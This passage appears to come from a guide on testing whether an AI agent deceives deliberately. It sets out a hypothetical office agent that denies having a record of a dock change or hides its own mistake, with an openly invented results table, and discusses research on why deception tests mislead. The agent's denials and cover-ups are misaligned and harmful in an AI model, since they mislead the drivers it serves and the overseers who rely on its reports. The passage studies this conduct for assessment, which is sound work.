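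The assessor can also repeat the situation with copies of the agent, as in the earlier tests of whether a note guides action. In the invented results below, three agents have note A in their context windows, and each denies having a record in 40 of its 100 runs. The assessor then changes one thing at a time.

| Situation | Agent that overlooks the note | Agent that hides its mistake | Agent that follows an instruction |
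|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Note A is the only search result | 4 | 40 | 40 |
| Note A has today's date | 40 | 3 | 40 |
| No instruction to deny | 40 | 40 | 3 |

An agent that overlooks the note is much more accurate when the note is the only thing it has to read. Putting today's date on the note removes the reason for a cover-up, because the agent could not have warned drivers on Tuesday about a change that happened on Friday. If an agent's denials nearly disappear with the new date, it must be using the note's contents to decide whether to deny having it. Real results would be less clear. For example, a model might also find it harder to deny a note that stands alone.

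### Why such tests can mislead

Smith and colleagues identify three problems in deciding whether a model is deceiving someone on purpose. One is that deceptive behavior may be only a habit. They compare it to a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may have learned only that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining when its owner is clearly skeptical, it probably isn't reasoning about what the owner believes. The office agent may likewise have learned "I have no record" as a stock reply. If it repeats this to a driver holding a printout of note A, habit is a better explanation than a plan to mislead.

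Models may also treat an artificial test as fiction. In one scenario from MASK, an honesty test, the model plays a secret service agent whom the US president asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, described its character's rigid posture and steady gaze, as if it were writing a story. When asked directly, newer and larger models generally rated most of the test's scenarios much less plausible than real instructions. A denial in a test like this is weak evidence that the model would deceive a real driver, so an assessor should keep the company's usual messages and tools in the trials.

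Finally, instructions can change what a model believes instead of making it lie. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another developer's model, and then found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. Telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. They conclude that the plain statement probably changed the model's belief about itself. The wording of the company's instruction therefore matters. An agent told "there has been no change of dock" may accept this and pass it on sincerely. But if the instruction is "tell drivers that there is no record of a change", an agent that has found note A can't use sincere belief as an excuse.

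Asking the agent whether it lied has a similar limit, because an agent that is keeping up a lie may also lie about having lied. Smith and colleagues think questioning is often enough to find out what a model believes, as long as its answers stay consistent when the wording changes. A program that detects deception from the model's activations could avoid relying on the agent's answers, but its makers would first need examples of denials they could confidently label as deliberate or honest. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers don't yet have enough of these.

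The company can simplify the investigation by saving the text of every search result with the reply. If it saves only the reply, an assessor may have to run the search again, and by then the agent may have added or deleted notes. Monday's search might return Note A first even though Friday's search missed it, and an honest mistake on Friday would then look like a lie.
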